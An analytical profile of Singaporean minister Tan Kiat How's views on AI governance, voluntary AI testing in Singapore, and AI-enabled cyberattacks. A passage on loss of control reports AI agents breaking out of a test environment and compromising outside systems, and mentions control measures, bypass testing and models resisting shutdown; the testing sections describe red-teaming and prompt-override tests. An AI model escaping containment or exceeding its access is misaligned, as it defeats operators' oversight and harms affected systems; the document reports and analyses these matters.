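# Tan Kiat How on AI governance and online safety in Singapore

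## Tan Kiat How's office and his general view of AI

Tan Kiat How (born 1977) is a Singaporean politician of the governing People's Action Party and a Senior Minister of State, a political office below that of full minister. He serves in both the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), where he works mainly on cybersecurity and digital infrastructure, and the Ministry of Health. Before he entered politics in 2020, he ran the agency that issued Singapore's first guidance on the governance of artificial intelligence. His statements on AI range from speeches about productivity at trade events to an answer in Parliament about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Singapore is a small state that does not expect to build the most capable AI models itself, and in these statements he explains what it intends to do with them.

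### Career and offices

Tan is a computer engineer by training. According to the biography in Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guest of Honour*, he spent close to 20 years in technology posts in the public service, starting as an IT consultant in the Ministry of Education. His last post before he became an agency head was Deputy Secretary (Cyber and Technology) at the communications ministry, where he helped refine the national cybersecurity strategy, according to *Tan Kiat How*, a profile from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

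On 1 January 2017 he became chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), with the task of merging two older agencies into it. He also became commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator. His successor at IMDA took over on 20 June 2020. These dates come from *New Chief Executive appointed to Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2020), by the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI), which was renamed MDDI in 2024.

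IMDA's work on AI governance began in those years. In June 2018, IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018) set out plans for an advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data, a research programme, and a discussion paper from the privacy commission. The Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies that deploy AI, followed in January 2019. IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020) describes the second edition, which came out a year later with a self-assessment guide and a collection of company cases.

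It is harder to say how much of this was Tan's own doing. S. Iswaran, the minister at the time, announced both editions at Davos. MCI credits Tan with guiding the privacy commission's development of the framework and calls the framework the first of its kind in the world, though IMDA's own release, *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), had claimed only a first for Asia. In *Opening Address by Mr Tan Kiat How*, Tan (2019) told a telecommunications and technology fair that regulators face "difficult trade-offs" between leaving industry enough space to innovate and protecting users' interests and society's trust in digital systems, and he has continued to pair these aims since.

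Tan was elected to Parliament in July 2020 for East Coast, a constituency that elects its members as a team. Two weeks later he took his first political office, as Minister of State in the Prime Minister's Office and the national development ministry, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (July 2020)* (2020). He became chairman of REACH, the government's feedback unit, at the same time. Parliament of Singapore's *Mr Tan Kiat How* dates his present office in the digital ministry (MDDI) to 13 June 2022. In May 2025 he moved from National Development to Health and kept his post in MDDI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2025)* (2025). No change to his posts was announced in the July 2026 reshuffle.

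### The ministry, its agencies and who speaks for what

MDDI makes policy on AI, cybersecurity, online safety and the government's own digital services. Two agencies do much of the detailed work. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) oversees the security of the computer systems that essential services such as power, banking and transport depend on. IMDA promotes the digital economy and regulates telecommunications and media; it also writes the country's AI guidance and enforces its codes on online safety. Tan ran IMDA for more than three years, and its double role as promoter and regulator partly explains why he so often speaks of adoption and safeguards together.

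The ministry's office-holders divide these subjects among themselves. The clearest picture of the division comes from the budget debate of March 2026, at the stage called the Committee of Supply, when Parliament examines the plans of each ministry in turn. MDDI's *COS 2026* (2026) lists four speeches:

| Office-holder | Rank in MDDI in March 2026 | Subject in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Josephine Teo | Minister | AI capabilities of firms and workers; AI governance |
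| Tan Kiat How | Senior Minister of State | Cybersecurity, including essential systems |
| Rahayu Mahzam | Minister of State | Online safety |
| Jasmin Lau | Minister of State | Digital government |

Teo, rather than Tan, is in effect Singapore's minister for AI. She opened the country's main AI safety conference two months later, and the ministry published her speech as *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026). But the division between their roles is loose, since Tan often speaks about AI, mostly to businesses, and cybersecurity now depends on what AI models can do.

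Four people speak for MDDI on related subjects, so statements need to be attributed consistently. Tan's speeches and spoken replies in Parliament count as his own statements, even though an office-holder speaks within government policy. Written replies to members' questions set out the government's position and are attributed to MDDI, unless the parliamentary record names Tan as the person who answered.

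### A technology like the internet

Tan gave the fullest statement of his general view in November 2025, at a summit of the European chamber of commerce in Singapore. In *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How At EuroCham AI Summit 2025* ("SMS" stands for Senior Minister of State), Tan (2025) discussed whether AI was a bubble. He left the valuation of particular companies to investors and said that the technology was here to stay. He said Singapore has always treated AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy instead of serving a single industry, and he grouped it with the internet, enterprise software and social media. He also repeated the familiar maxim that people overestimate the effects of new technologies in the short term and underestimate them in the long term.

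If AI resembles the internet, a government's job is to help firms adopt it, train workers to use it and deal with abuses as they appear. Tan went on to describe roughly that programme, with up to S$150 million to give companies access to cloud credits, AI tools and advice, over 50 companies building AI centres with government help, and subsidised training. The comparison is open to doubt, however, because nine months later, in August 2026, Tan was describing AI systems that pursue goals with less human guidance, which enterprise software never did.

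His evidence that adoption was going well needs some care. In the EuroCham speech he cited a study by his ministry in which the share of surveyed companies using AI rose from about five in ten in 2024 to seven in ten in 2025. He also cited a Microsoft report that put use among working-age adults at 58.6%. Six months later, Tan (2026), in *Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at the ATxEnterprise 2026 Opening Ceremony*, said that adoption among enterprises rose from 4.3% in 2023 to 23.5% in 2025. He did not reconcile the two figures for 2025, which differ by a factor of three. Different samples or different definitions of adoption probably account for the gap. Both series show rapid growth, but his claim in November that Singapore was past the early days of experimentation is easier to believe if seven in ten firms use AI than if fewer than one in four do. Workers may be ahead of their employers, since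 in the May speech he put the share of surveyed workers using AI tools at 73.8%.

Speaking about governance to the EuroCham audience, Tan compared AI development to driving down a mountain path with a sharp turn ahead, where guard rails and speed bumps must be in place before anyone reaches the bend. The dangers he named were social. He said technology might divide people or leave some of them behind. But his examples of guard rails were technical, chiefly the AI Verify Foundation, which supports Singapore's voluntary testing of AI systems, and a scheme in which specialist firms test companies' generative AI applications. Such tests can show whether a hospital's chatbot gives sound answers, but they have little to do with whether a society stays united. The part of his speech on training is more relevant to that concern.

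The picture also assumes someone knows where the bend is. Teo has been more doubtful about this, saying in July 2026 that the errors and safety problems of AI agents are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

### Using AI well when others build it

If AI is a general-purpose technology, a country can benefit from it without inventing it. Tan made this case most directly in March 2026 at an event held by the German software company SAP. In *Keynote Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at SAP d-com*, Tan (2026) said that Singapore may be too small in land, power, population and market to lead in frontier AI models, but that it can rebuild its strong industries in finance, logistics and advanced manufacturing around AI. He said that laying AI over existing processes "will never work". One of his examples was an agent, built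 by a team at SAP, that does daily cash-management work and cut the time needed to check each banking group's statements and balances from seven minutes to two, a real saving but far short of redesigning a sector.

In two speeches on 26 August 2026, he turned this into something like a general thesis. "AI is becoming abundant. Capability is becoming scarce," said Tan (2026), in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at Snowflake World Tour Singapore*, at an event of the American data company Snowflake. He argued that models improve every day and access to them gets cheaper, so most competitors will soon have similar tools and access will stop being an advantage. A firm or country will instead stand out by its ability to choose the right problems, reorganise its work and keep adapting as the models change. At AIMX, an industry event, Tan (2026), in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at AIMX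 Singapore*, drew the practical lesson that people should start with the problem rather than the technology. Because AI has lowered the skill needed to build a working tool, a nurse who sees where a clinical routine breaks down may be better placed to fix it than a programmer.

This is sound advice for a company, though not especially new. As a national strategy, it depends on developers abroad continuing to sell their best models to everyone, a premise Tan did not examine in either speech. He did mention the growing choice of open models, which offer some protection, but a country that builds on other people's models is still vulnerable if the best ones become restricted for commercial or security reasons.

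The Snowflake speech also contains his main statement on AI agents, systems that act through software tools instead of only answering questions. Business use of AI is moving from data towards action, he said, "but it must be governed action". To be useful, he said, an agent needs reliable and current data, the right context, access to the right systems and clear permissions, and people must be able to monitor it and improve it over time. These conditions would also serve as controls, and he discussed them that way a month later.

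### Jobs, skill and creativity

Tan has become less reassuring about AI's effect on jobs. In July 2025 he told staff of the bank DBS, "AI cannot take over your job, that is clear," and compared the challenge to earlier waves of technology (Tan, 2025, *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at DBS Live Fulfilled Carnival*). That November he acknowledged to technology workers that they had concerns about their roles (Tan, 2025, *Keynote Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at Compact AI Symposium 2025*). At AIMX in August 2026 he voiced workers' worry about what they will be worth once AI can do much of their present jobs. He answered that AI should take on more of the execution while people move towards judgement, relationships and responsibility. He no longer said that jobs were safe, and he said that none of the good outcomes would happen automatically.

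The most original idea in these speeches is that employers should "automate the task, not the learning". Tan told the Snowflake audience that some tasks are wasteful and AI may as well remove them, but others are formative because beginners acquire judgement and confidence by doing them. He gave an example from his other ministry. A hospital may want to automate decision support and improve diagnosis, but its nurses and doctors must still gain the experience that lets them judge whether the machine is right.

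This explains the risk better than the usual talk of reskilling, because it shows how a firm could become more productive each year while running out of experienced people. Employers have a weak incentive to prevent this, since automating junior work saves them money at once, whereas the cost of having too few experienced staff arrives years later and falls partly on other employers. Tan appealed to employers' sense of responsibility and announced no rule. Public money will address part of the problem. At the SAP event, he announced a scheme under which SAP and IMDA will hire and train 50 AI scientists and engineers over three years. That is a small number compared with the government's target, which he cited in the same speech, of making 100,000 workers ready for AI.

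He has applied the same division of labour to the arts. According to AsiaOne's *Local stories and human creativity will remain key in AI era* (2026), Tan told the Asia TV Forum on 2 December 2026 that technology widens the possibilities of storytelling, while human imagination and judgement give stories their depth and meaning. He pointed to Singaporean films that had just won Golden Horse awards. The awards are good evidence that local stories can succeed abroad, but they don't show what AI can or cannot write. His confidence on that point reads more as a hope, and a statement of what Singapore wants to fund, than as a forecast.

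### Loss of control

When Tan discusses AI's risks in speeches to businesses, he focuses on trust, jobs, social division and the loss of skill. He rarely mentions the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. In August he noted that agents act with less human direction, then turned to what companies could do with them. Others in the ministry had been more direct. Lau told Parliament in February 2026 that Singapore must stay in control of AI, according to Mothership's *S'pore must find a way forward that keeps people together* (2026).

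Tan spoke about AI safeguards on 24 September 2026, at a forum on relations between Singapore and China. By then, AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of a test environment, compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face and entered an Australian government health-statistics portal. As Lee reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026), Tan called for credible ways to evaluate models that can assist in cyber operations or biological research, or "take actions on their own". He said countries should agree on when a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards, such as control over access to dangerous capabilities, limits on the tools and systems it can reach, monitoring and logging, tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, and operators who can intervene when necessary. He also warned against letting competition turn into "recklessness".

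This list goes well beyond the guard rails in the EuroCham speech, and most of its items are standard measures for containing a system that might misbehave, but Tan presents them as matters of engineering and diplomacy. In Lee's account and the ministry's transcripts of the EuroCham, SAP, AIMX and Snowflake speeches, he does not discuss a model that resists its operators' efforts to stop it, or say what should happen if a developer cannot show that its safeguards work.

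## AI Verify, voluntary testing and international cooperation

Tan's main statement on how to make AI trustworthy is a keynote he gave on 29 May 2025 at ATxSummit, part of a large technology conference in Singapore. Tan (2025), in *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2*, presented the lessons of a trial in which outside specialists tested companies' generative AI applications, and released draft testing guidelines that drew on the trial. The trial was voluntary, as are the guidelines. Tan argued that companies have a commercial reason to test their AI, because customers who do not trust it will hesitate to use it. Members of Parliament have since asked several times whether that is enough.

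### Three frameworks and a checklist

The trial added practical testing to the guidance Singapore had been issuing since its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019. A version for generative AI followed in 2024. It covers nine dimensions, including accountability, data, security, incident reporting and testing, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

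In January 2026 Teo launched a third framework at Davos, for AI agents. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), companies should choose suitable tasks for agents and limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data. A person should approve significant steps, technical controls should apply throughout the agent's life, and users need training. MDDI also warned of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable. This is a difficulty for a framework that relies on human approval, because people are likely to check an agent less carefully as its performance improves.

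AI Verify is more like a checklist than an exam. Its testing framework sets out 11 principles, such as safety, fairness and human oversight, and the processes by which a company can put them into practice. One such process is regular testing for safety and possible harms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA set up in 2023, develops the testing software. By May 2026 it had more than 250 corporate members, according to the Singapore government's update to its national AI strategy.

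### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how to test AI applications directly, because a checklist can show that a company has a testing process without showing that its chatbot works. They paired each company with at least one specialist testing firm. The company's application had to use a large language model (LLM) or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and it had to be live or planned for release. Each company named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers chose measures, assembled test data and ran the tests.

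Tan said that more than 30 companies from 8 jurisdictions and 10 sectors had taken part. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists 17 companies with applications and 16 testers. About half of them were in Singapore and the rest were in eight other jurisdictions, so Tan's figure of eight seems to leave out Singapore. The applications included a chatbot at Changi Airport, a tool that drafts emails to a bank's wealthy clients and software that screens job candidates. Only five of the 17 applications served the public or customers, and the other 12 served staff inside an organisation.

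Tan took the turnout as a sign that businesses want to get generative AI right. That is a fair conclusion about the businesses that volunteered, but turnout is weak evidence about the others. IMDA and the foundation also chose not to ask for the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit companies. The pilot therefore provides evidence about how firms test, but not about how many applications were safe.

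Most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Guardrails AI, one of the testers, wrote in the report that catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts for each type of risk, and IMDA repeated the figure in the Starter Kit. The figure is too low. If every prompt has the same independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 10,000, this is about 63%, and it takes about 92,000 prompts to reach 99.99%. An application that fails on one prompt in a thousand would complete a 300-prompt test without failing about three times in four.

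### Tan's four lessons

The lessons Tan drew closely match the foundation's recommendations. The first was that risks depend on how the AI is used. Fourtitude, whose customer-service chatbot was meant for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities, while Changi General Hospital worried about software getting facts wrong in a patient's medical report. Tan added that companies should also work out which risks are not relevant. This saves effort, but a company making that choice may leave out a risk that falls mainly on someone else.

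He then warned that companies would have to create much of their test data. Thirteen of the 17 pairs called this a major difficulty. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records but still needed experts to make new annotations. For the airport chatbot, Guardrails AI invented types of user, then used human ideas and a language model to write many unusual questions.

The hospital's application is also the best example of Tan's advice to look inside a system. It summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient under standard medical guidelines. At first the testers compared only the final output with what a human expert would write. Softserve, the testing firm, then added two checks. It compared the facts the model had extracted from the reports with the expert's list, and it ran the extracted facts through the guideline's fixed decision tree to find the recommendation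 they implied. These checks let a tester tell whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. They used ordinary code, so the hospital also relied less on one language model to grade another.

Tan said language models can help to evaluate results but need careful design, calibration and human oversight, and that simpler methods sometimes work as well. The AI Verify Foundation agreed but put more emphasis on the need for language models, because human grading alone is too slow and expensive at scale. Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC warned in the same report that a language model used as a judge might be biased if it came from the same model family as the application, although PwC had not seen this in its own work.

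Tan mentioned human oversight only briefly, while the foundation stressed that experts are needed at every stage and that organisations underestimate how much of the experts' time testing takes. In a hospital, these experts are doctors who would otherwise be seeing patients.

### The Starter Kit and Project Moonshot

The Testing Starter Kit, which Tan released as draft guidelines, was meant for companies that want to test an application but do not know where to begin. More than 60 companies commented on the draft, and IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026. It covers five risks: false or invented answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that trick an application into unsafe output. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, which gives instructions for running the kit's tests, lists four risks but not bias, so IMDA seems to have added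 bias after the draft.

The tests run on Project Moonshot, the foundation's open-source toolkit. Moonshot sends an application a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers, and it also supports red teaming, in which people or software probe for weaknesses. Tan said that seven baseline tests were available on Moonshot but did not name them. The Cookbooks list comes to seven if AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, counts once for harmful content and once for privacy, so these are probably the tests he meant:

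| Test | What it measures | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge across 57 subjects | 17,487 |
| Facts About Singapore | Local knowledge, such as history and public housing | 276 |
| AILuminate (12 hazard categories) | Handling of requests about crime, weapons, self-harm, medical advice and similar topics | 900 |
| Singapore Safety Questions | Handling of topics that are culturally or legally sensitive in Singapore | 59 |
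| Real Toxicity Prompts | Tendency to produce toxic text | 198,884 |
| AILuminate Privacy | Handling of requests for private information | 100 |
| CyberSecEval | Resistance to prompts that try to override instructions | 251 |

These are ready-made tests, and participants in the pilot had rarely used such tests except to check for unsafe content. MMLU, for example, doesn't test whether a shop's chatbot knows the shop's refund policy, and only 25 of the AILuminate prompts concern medical advice. IMDA recognises this limitation and encourages companies to write their own test questions, which is harder but probably provides most of the value.

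The pilot became a permanent programme on 7 July 2025. MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) reports that the new AI Assurance Sandbox also covers AI agents and that sector regulators can join. Testing lasts up to three months and ends in a case study or report. The AI Verify Foundation states that the Sandbox does not give regulatory approval. By May 2026 the Sandbox had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors, a small number compared with the 10,000 businesses the government wants to help adopt AI over three years.

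### An illustration: a hospital chatbot

An invented example shows how a hospital might follow the kit. Suppose its chatbot answers patients' questions before a colonoscopy.

The hospital would test the chatbot after the developers had built in the safeguards and before any patient used it, then again after changes. It would first identify what could go wrong. The chatbot might give false instructions about medicines, reveal another patient's details or respond badly to someone who mentions suicide. Bias in decisions matters less here, unless the chatbot also helps to decide who is seen first. The hospital would then set its pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results. IMDA leaves the marks to each organisation but recommends "hard-gates" for severe harms. The hospital might accept no failures on questions about self-harm or medicines, but accept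 95% accuracy on questions about parking.

Clinicians next write about 150 questions with model answers, in line with IMDA's advice of 100 to 200 for a broad topic. The testers break each answer into separate claims and calculate two scores:

- Precision is the number of accurate claims divided by all the claims in the chatbot's answer.
- Completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by all the claims in the model answer.

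If the reference answer has five instructions and the chatbot gives four of them correctly, its precision is 100% and its completeness 80%. Despite these scores, the answer is dangerous if the missing instruction was to stop taking a blood thinner, so the hospital needs a separate pass/fail check for medicines as well as an average score.

The testers also check which document the chatbot used, since it may have given the right answer from a leaflet about a different procedure. A language model can grade the remaining answers, and clinicians grade a sample to see whether their grades match the model's. Other testers try to get the chatbot to ignore its instructions. If it fails a gate, the hospital fixes the fault and tests again. But because the kit is voluntary, the hospital could still launch the chatbot without fixing it, or keep the result private.

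### Whether the rules should bind

Members of Parliament from both sides have pressed this point. In October 2025 Andre Low, of the opposition Workers' Party, asked for a specific plan to regulate AI agents, and asked whether it would include new legal powers. MDDI (2025) replied that many risks from agents extend existing ones and that existing laws and guidelines apply. The ministry was reviewing how to strengthen those laws and guidelines but did not commit to new powers. The government's technology agency was also experimenting with agents in public services.

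Language models are unpredictable enough that some harm may occur even after a company has taken reasonable precautions. In May 2026, Cai Yinzhou, a member of the governing party, asked whether the government was considering strict liability, under which a company pays for such harm without anyone having to prove that it was at fault. MDDI (2026) accepted that residual risks may persist, said the courts could apply existing tort and contract law, and promised to study whether there were gaps. The reference to tort does not fully answer Cai's question, because a negligence claim normally fails if the defendant took reasonable care, as in the case he described. Contract law can help a company's customers, but usually not a stranger harmed by its product.

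The same month, the strategy update said that the government was assessing the need for "horizontal AI legislation", a law that applies across sectors. Alex Yeo, also of the governing party, then asked what would justify regulation and whether the ministry would require human oversight of automated decisions, such as those in hiring. MDDI (2026) answered in July that the need for regulation depends on how a technology is deployed, the nature of the harm and whether existing measures deal with it effectively. The government will act where those measures fall short and it can design a suitable response, as it did with a law against manipulated images of election candidates, but the ministry gave no threshold. On hiring, it cited the coming Workplace Fairness Act. A duty to hire fairly does not by itself require a person to look at the decision, and the ministry did not say whether it would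 require human oversight. When Cai asked in August about mandatory rules for high-consequence uses of agents, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July reply.

Tan himself addressed the subject in Parliament that October. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that he said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for more autonomous systems. The ministry had told Low almost the same thing a year earlier, although the framework for agents had appeared in between.

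In his keynote, Tan based his case for the voluntary approach on the idea that "trust is a business risk". He said that competitiveness suffers when customers hesitate. This makes sense for an airport chatbot, because travellers notice bad answers and complain. The argument is much weaker for software that screens job candidates, where the customer is the employer. A candidate who is wrongly rejected may never learn why, and the employer never finds out how well that person would have done the job. A company can therefore keep its customers' trust while harming other people. Buyers also cannot easily reward a company that tested well if the test results stay private.

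The pilot also suggests that legal duties create some of the motivation for testing that Tan attributes to the market. Compliance with existing regulation was among the risks companies were most interested in, and the firm with the recruitment tool chose to test for bias partly because employment laws in many countries make it a concern.

There is still a good argument for waiting to require testing by law. Teo (2025) pointed out in April, in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, that Singapore has high standards in aviation, healthcare and finance, but that the science of AI safety is at an early stage. If experts do not yet agree on what a good test is, a legal requirement may produce little more than paperwork. The government says voluntary frameworks let it test its assumptions first. Singapore is also helping to write an international standard for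 testing generative AI.

But this argument applies more to technical pass marks than to other kinds of duty. A law could require companies to report serious failures, or to let people appeal to a human being, before anyone has settled how to score a chatbot. Singapore already imposes binding duties on owners of critical systems and on large online platforms, so it has no general objection to them. Teo herself seems to be moving towards binding rules for AI. Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, reports that she said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation, where the rules are mandatory.

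### A "trusted node"

Tan told the ATxSummit that Singapore was building a home for AI as "a trusted node in a wider international community". His example was an agreement between AI Singapore, the national AI programme, and the United Nations Development Programme. The two would extend a Singaporean AI literacy programme beyond Asia, write teaching materials with educators and explore first projects in Southeast Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific Islands. This development work may help people use AI and recognise its risks, but it has little to do with making the systems themselves safer.

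Teo has led Singapore's diplomacy on AI safety. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she announced a report on joint tests with Japan of the safety of language models in ten languages, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025). Two months later, she opened a meeting in Singapore of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, which produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research in three areas. MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* lists these areas as building trustworthy systems, evaluating their risks, and monitoring them and intervening after deployment.

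The Consensus covers the models underlying AI applications, which the Assurance Pilot took as given when it tested the applications. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns these models. GovInsider's *Singapore launches upgraded version of Southeast Asia’s LLM MERaLiON* (2025) reports that Teo hosted a closed-door discussion of the document among ministers from 18 countries at the same ATxSummit where Tan gave his keynote. The Consensus remains a research agenda and binds no government or company. Experts met for a second time in May 2026. That July, Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, told governments in Geneva that Singapore had hosted these meetings because so much about AI risks is still unknown.

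Tan does not appear to have represented Singapore at an AI safety summit abroad. Janil Puthucheary, then a Senior Minister of State in the two ministries where Tan now serves, was in Seoul for the May 2024 summit, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit*, 2024). Teo attended the later summits in Paris and New Delhi.

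Tan made his main contribution on the subject at home, in his September 2026 speech to the forum on relations with China. That month Singapore had joined more than 20 countries in backing a call, started by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control of frontier AI. Lee reports that, besides the evaluations and safeguards he listed, Tan wanted agreements to report incidents and share information, so that countries could learn from one another's failures, and channels of communication that stay open "even when competition is intense". He did not ask countries to adopt the same regulations. The proposal is modest, and rival governments might accept it. It would be more convincing if Singapore required the same of its own companies, since incident reporting is so far one of the nine dimensions of its voluntary framework for generative AI.

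## His answer to Parliament on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Singapore lets companies decide whether to test their AI, but the Cybersecurity Act requires owners of essential computer systems, which it calls critical information infrastructure (CII), to protect those systems. CSA sets minimum security standards for CII and can order its owners to act. In the March 2026 budget debate, Tan explained how the government would help CII owners defend against attackers backed by foreign states. Two months later, he had to tell Parliament how the country would cope with an AI model that the government could not test.

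### Help for the owners of critical systems

On 9 February 2026, three weeks before the debate, the government disclosed that a group called UNC3886 had targeted Singapore's main telecommunications operators in 2025. UNC3886 is an advanced persistent threat, the term for a skilled attacker, often working for a state, that tries to stay inside a network for a long time. CSA (2026) reported that the government and the operators contained the intrusion without disruption to services, and found no evidence that the attackers had obtained customer data.

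Tan (2026), in *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Committee of Supply Debate*, said that most CII owners are private companies that specialise in delivering their services rather than in cybersecurity, yet they face some of the best attackers in the world. One security chief had told him it was like bringing "a knife to a gun fight". A power company also has reason to spend on security only up to what a breach would cost it, but a long blackout would cost everyone else far more. That gives a government grounds both to regulate these companies and to help them, and Tan proposed both.

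The government would share selected classified intelligence with CII owners so that they could recognise attacks sooner, and give them its own threat detection systems to use alongside commercial products. It had already begun installing these systems at some companies. Tan conceded that some intrusions would still go unnoticed.

Tan also said CSA was considering whether its standards should cover ordinary office networks that connect to critical systems, because attackers often enter through them. CSA wanted to carry out on-site reviews with owners as well as read outside auditors' reports. CII owners, their auditors and some licensed security firms would need the Cyber Trust mark, a certificate for an organisation's cybersecurity practices. Tan also planned stricter minimum standards for home routers.

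In the same debate, opposition member Gerald Giam wanted the government to go beyond defence by naming attackers where it could and warning them that hiding dormant malicious code in Singapore's infrastructure would bring calibrated countermeasures (Giam, 2026, *Speech by Gerald Giam On MDDI*). Tan's speech dealt only with defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not punish a state for trying. Giam acknowledged the diplomatic sensitivities of naming state-linked groups, and these are probably greater for a small country.

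Tan also answered a question about quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use if they become powerful enough. He expected the main defence to be post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe a quantum computer cannot solve quickly. He took the standards of the US agency NIST as Singapore's baseline. He saw a smaller role for quantum key distribution, which uses quantum physics to share secret keys and needs special equipment. He was open to changing this approach if other methods proved effective. In May he announced a pilot on quantum-safe technology, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore launches new AI, cybersecurity and quantum-readiness programmes* (2026).

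### The reply on Mythos

By then, attention had moved to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to a limited set of partners. Anthropic said it could find unknown software flaws and exploit them without human direction. Four members of Parliament filed questions about such models, and Tan answered them together on 5 May 2026 (MDDI, 2026).

Tan began by saying that the government did not have access to Mythos and that he knew of no local bank that did. He said Singapore does not assume that it will always get early access to frontier models.

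He then said that the model's abilities were "part of a continuum rather than a step change". His evidence was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already comparable in cybersecurity and more widely available. He expected open-source models to reach similar abilities within months. The comparison with GPT-5.5 shows that Mythos was not unique, so Anthropic's restrictions alone could not contain the risk. It is weaker evidence that progress was gradual, because two companies can make the same leap at about the same time.

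Saktiandi Supaat, one of the four members, had asked whether AI-enabled attacks were a new class of systemic financial risk, one that can spread from a single institution to the whole system. Tan said they amplified an existing risk. He was right about the mechanism, since many banks already depended on the same software and suppliers before AI could search them for flaws. But the size of a risk can matter as much as its category. If attackers can exploit a shared flaw at many banks within hours, a plan that assumes banks will fail one at a time may be of little use. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the banks, had called in the heads of the major financial institutions to discuss the threat.

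Tan gave examples of how criminals were already using AI, including malware that rewrites parts of itself to avoid detection and a fake video call that led an employee to transfer $25.6 million. He said nobody had yet seen fully autonomous AI agents carry out an attack campaign from start to finish, but that this was "a matter of time".

### What he asked of boards

Tan told boards and chief executives to take charge of five things themselves instead of leaving them to the IT department:

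1. Redo the risk assessment, because attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw after someone discovers it.
2. Know what the organisation runs. Most breaches start with something nobody manages, such as a forgotten system or a supplier's software.
3. Install security updates faster, and monitor systems continuously instead of relying on periodic audits.
4. Govern the organisation's own use of AI, which can create new weaknesses when staff connect it to sensitive data or critical systems.
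5. Use AI to detect attacks and respond to them.

Only the last two are specific to AI, and Tan presented the whole list as a matter of getting the fundamentals right. That is reasonable, because if AI mainly helps attackers exploit ordinary weaknesses more quickly, fixing them becomes more valuable.

The third request is the hardest to meet, because updating the computers that run a power station or a railway can interrupt the service. When Yip Hon Weng, another of the four members, asked about this, Tan pointed to established practices, such as installing an update in stages and preparing a way to reverse it. These limit disruption but take time. Less than three weeks earlier, Tan (2026) had said in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference* that the time available to fix a flaw might shrink "from days to minutes", which is too short for a staged update. If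 he was right, owners of such systems will have to depend more on isolating them, catching intruders early and recovering quickly, and he said less about these in May.

### Assessing a model without access

Louis Chua, an opposition member, asked how the government could assess such models. Tan said the government could not test Mythos directly without access to it. CSA instead relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with the major AI companies, and it was working with partners who had access. If credible evidence of a serious risk to important systems emerged, CSA would advise their owners to update and strengthen them. The government was also developing its own AI tools for finding weaknesses, so that it would not depend on any single outside party.

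This may be enough to decide what owners should do. A company does not need to know exactly how capable a model is before it removes a forgotten server. The method is less useful for early warning, because most of the information comes from the developer or organisations the developer has chosen. Britain was better placed because its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos in April. Singapore could read what the institute published, but it could not choose the tests or try the model against the kinds of system its own utilities run.

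### Continuum or changed baseline

Tan's published reply is headed "Progression, Not Paradigm Shift". On the same day, CSA's chief executive, David Koh, wrote in a letter to the boards of all CII owners that frontier AI had "materially shifted the cybersecurity baseline". *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026) quotes Koh's warning that the assumptions behind companies' existing controls and response plans "may no longer be valid". Koh asked each board to commission a review covering five areas that closely match Tan's five requests.

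Both statements can be true, because Tan was describing what AI can do and Koh was describing what it means for defenders. Attackers can improve steadily until a company's old routine stops working. Suppose a company takes ten days to install an update. It is safe when attackers need 30 or even 20 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, but once they need only five, each new flaw leaves it exposed for five days.

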